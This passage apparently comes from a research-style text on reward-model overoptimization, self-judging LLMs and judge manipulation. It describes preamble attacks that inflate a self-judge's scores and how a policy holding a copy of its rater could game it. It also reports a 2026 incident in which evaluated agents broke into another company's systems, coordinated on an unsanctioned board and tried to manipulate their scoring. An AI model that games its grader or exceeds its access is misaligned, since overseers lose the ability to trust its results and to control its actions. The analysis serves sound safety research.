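Optimisation finds such errors even when they are rare. Suppose an obsolete phrase, like the one in the earlier example, appears in one draft in 1,000 and earns it the highest possible score, whatever its quality. Best-of-n sampling picks a draft with the phrase whenever the sample contains one:

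| Drafts sampled | Chance that the winner contains the phrase |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | more than 99.99% |

The reward model and its error rate on ordinary drafts are the same in every row. Reinforcement learning goes further, because each success makes the phrase more likely in later drafts.

### What later work confirms and revises

The same pattern appears in methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score and found that the reinforcement learning formula fitted them well, but a quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-n formula, had a similar error. The rise and fall is therefore better established than its exact formula. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length,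 and correcting for length did not remove the overoptimization.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They prove that in a simplified setting, with $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the gain in true quality is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

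where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of quality among answers and $p$ is the chance that any given answer is relevant to a new prompt.

Each term in the minimum comes from a limit on selection. The first term is $K$ because the best of $n$ independent normal draws is at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above average, and choosing it takes a KL divergence of about $\log n$. The second term arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the new prompt. The comparisons provide no information about the quality of any other answer, so the policy can do no better than choose the best of those.

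If $p$ is one in 1,000, for example, 300,000 comparisons support a KL budget of about 6.4, which best-of-n sampling reaches at about 1,600 drafts. Beyond that budget, the policy can keep changing, but the data are not enough to determine which changes are improvements.

Aouad and colleagues assume that the qualities of different answers are unrelated, like those of a random oracle. A real reward model generalises from one draft to similar ones, and the theory represents this generalisation only through $p$. The proof of what is achievable also uses an ideal proxy, which gives each answer its expected quality given the comparisons. Against that proxy, the gain would level off but never fall. The fall in Gao and colleagues' curves therefore reflects the gap between trained reward models and this ideal, not just a shortage of data.

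Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of $M$ with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. As $M$ rose from 600 to 300,000, the highest gold score followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, this 500-fold increase in comparisons would raise it by only about 40 per cent. The trend persisted when random noise flipped a third of the labels.

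The exact form is less certain. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2 per cent of the variation and plain $\log M$ 99.0. With noisy labels, plain $\log M$ fitted that proxy slightly better. The square root fitted the larger proxies better. Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy, so they have not shown that the rule holds with human labels or when the policy is being trained.

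### Order and wording

A language model that acts as a judge reads its instructions, the question and the answers as one text, and anything in that text can affect the verdict. For example, two of the judges that Norman and colleagues tested favoured answers in one position. An oracle can represent this if the order of the answers counts as part of the question, and a developer can cancel a constant bias by asking in both orders.

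Sensitivity to wording is harder to remove, although wording hardly mattered in one test. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, studied models that judge their own answers and train on the verdicts. They trained Llama-3.1-8B this way on safety questions, using three versions of the judging instructions, while GPT-5 supplied independent verdicts. After three rounds of training, the share of good answers was 92.2, 92.4 and 92.5 per cent.

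The wording of the questions mattered much more than the judging instructions. Zhu and colleagues trained another model to write a short preamble to each question that would raise the self-judge's score without changing GPT-5's verdict. With these preambles, the share of good answers after three rounds was only 71.3 to 73.1 per cent, depending on the judging instructions. A developer who tested only the instructions would have concluded that the judge was stable.

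In Zhu and colleagues' most dramatic result, the smaller Llama-3.2-3B fell from 88.6 to 32.1 per cent with the preambles. Even without any attack it fell to 45.4 per cent, so most of the drop came from training on its own verdicts.

### Judges related to the policy

Developers often build the judge and the policy from the same base model, so they may share mistakes. Suppose a policy gets 10 per cent of a contract's clauses wrong. If the judge misses one in ten of those mistakes, 1 per cent of the contract's clauses are wrong and undetected. If it misses six in ten because it shares the misreading behind them, the figure is 6 per cent. Testing the judge on clauses by other authors might not reveal the difference.

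Few measurements isolate the effect of a common origin, but two of Zhu and colleagues' experiments bear on it. In the first, they built attacks using one model and applied them to another. Attacks built with Llama-3.2-3B did more damage to Llama-3.1-8B than attacks built with Qwen2.5-7B, but only by 1.2 to 2.2 percentage points after three rounds. Both families seem to share most of the weaknesses that these attacks exploited, although the comparison covers only one target and two source models.

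In the second, Zhu and colleagues used GPT-5 and a small safety model, Qwen3Guard, to evaluate a policy based on Qwen2.5-7B. The share of answers judged good differed by at most one percentage point, so Qwen3Guard was not noticeably more lenient towards the related policy. The two judges could still have disagreed about individual answers.

Different origins do not guarantee independent errors either, as the mistakes that GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 shared on financial questions showed.

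Shared errors also make the over-optimisation curves harder to interpret. Gao and colleagues' gold and proxy models had the same architecture, and they warn that correlation between reward models may limit how well their results apply to people. A policy that exploits an error common to both models raises both scores, so the exploit looks like an improvement. Aouad and colleagues used a Llama-based gold model and Qwen proxies, which probably reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

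### Judges that change during training

The oracle in the theorems is a fixed function, but developers sometimes update the judge as the policy improves. *J-Zero* (2026) argues for updating it because a fixed reward model may limit how much a policy can improve. In *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026), an agent writes itself guidance at each step, and this guidance also supplies part of its reward. Training the guidance and the policy together beat strong baselines on simulated household, science and shopping tasks, whereas guidance learned beforehand gave unstable or short-lived gains.

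Gao and colleagues' formula suggests how much updates could help if each one used fresh human judgements. Suppose the developer splits a training run of total distance $d$ into $k$ equal parts and trains a new reward model before each. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score rises by

$$\beta\, d \log k$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, a single run peaks at a gain of 1.36, and four parts covering the same distance would reach 3.24. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail when the parts become too short, but they did not test it.

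Updates that use the judge's own verdicts are riskier. To measure the risk, Zhu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B using its own verdicts in two ways. In one, the policy and the judge were the same model, so each update changed both. In the other, a frozen copy of the original model judged every round. They corrupted some of the verdicts in the first round, which was identical for both, and did not intervene after that. The table shows the change in the share of good answers over the next two rounds, in percentage points.

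| First-round agreement with GPT-5 | Judge changes with the policy | Frozen judge |
|---|---|---|
| 80.6% | −1.6 | 0 to −0.1 |
| 76.3% | −7.2 | 0 to −0.1 |
| 72.1% | −12.8 | −0.1 |
| 67.8% | −9.2 | −0.4 |
| 17.0% | −48.8 | −6.0 |

With the frozen judge, moderate corruption did almost all its damage in the first round. With the changing judge, bad verdicts made the model a worse judge, which led to more bad verdicts in the next round. The preamble attack followed the same pattern. Both policies lost about 9 points in the first round, then the one with the changing judge lost another 9.3 while the one with the frozen judge recovered 1.6.

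When nobody corrupted the verdicts, the changing judge's agreement with GPT-5 rose from 84.8 to 91.1 per cent over three rounds, and the share of good answers rose from 89.9 to 92.2 per cent. The agreement rates are less impressive than they look. A judge that passed every answer would have agreed with GPT-5 more often at both points, though it would have given the policy nothing to learn from.

A frozen judge can also be a poor one from the start. When Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions they had chosen because its verdicts were unreliable, the share of good answers fell from 86.6 to 79.4 per cent even with a frozen judge. Their own remedy did a little better, at 81.7 per cent. It relies on access to the weights:

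1. Before each round, compute how the verdicts on 16 sample answers would change with each of the model's parameters.
2. During training, split each update into a part that would change those verdicts and a part that would not.
3. Halve the first part and keep the second.

With this method, Llama-3.2-3B gave 84.4 per cent good answers after ordinary training, compared with 45.4 per cent without it. It had started at 88.6 per cent. A developer who could only query the judge could not make this split.

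A changing judge resembles the stateful oracle used to model tired lawyers, except that training the policy changes the state. The debate theorems still apply to each version of the judge separately. But the latest version may accept a contract that the original would have rejected, and the theorems give no reason to trust one version over the other.

### Keeping the judge hidden from the policy

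In the oracle model, the policy knows no more about the judge's workings than the training process does. A learned rater, however, is stored as files, and a policy that obtained a copy could privately score 10,000 drafts and submit only the highest-scoring one. The developer would see one query, even though the policy had applied as much optimisation pressure as best-of-10,000 sampling.

Gao and colleagues thought their models were not capable enough to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that their formulas might break down once models were. By 2026, agents were trying to understand how their graders worked. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's report for the testing organisation METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), examines an incident that July in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during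 an evaluation. It describes a hack that lasted several days, which the agents coordinated on a message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Cotra said that the agents kept coordinating after they had found the answers, and turned to understanding and manipulating the scoring system.

The incident happened during an evaluation, and outsiders can only infer the agents' motives from what they wrote and did. Still, a proof that assumes the policy knows the judge only through its answers does not apply to a policy that can read the judge's code. To rely on such a proof, developers have to keep the judge's code, weights and records out of the policy's reach, and test whether they have succeeded.
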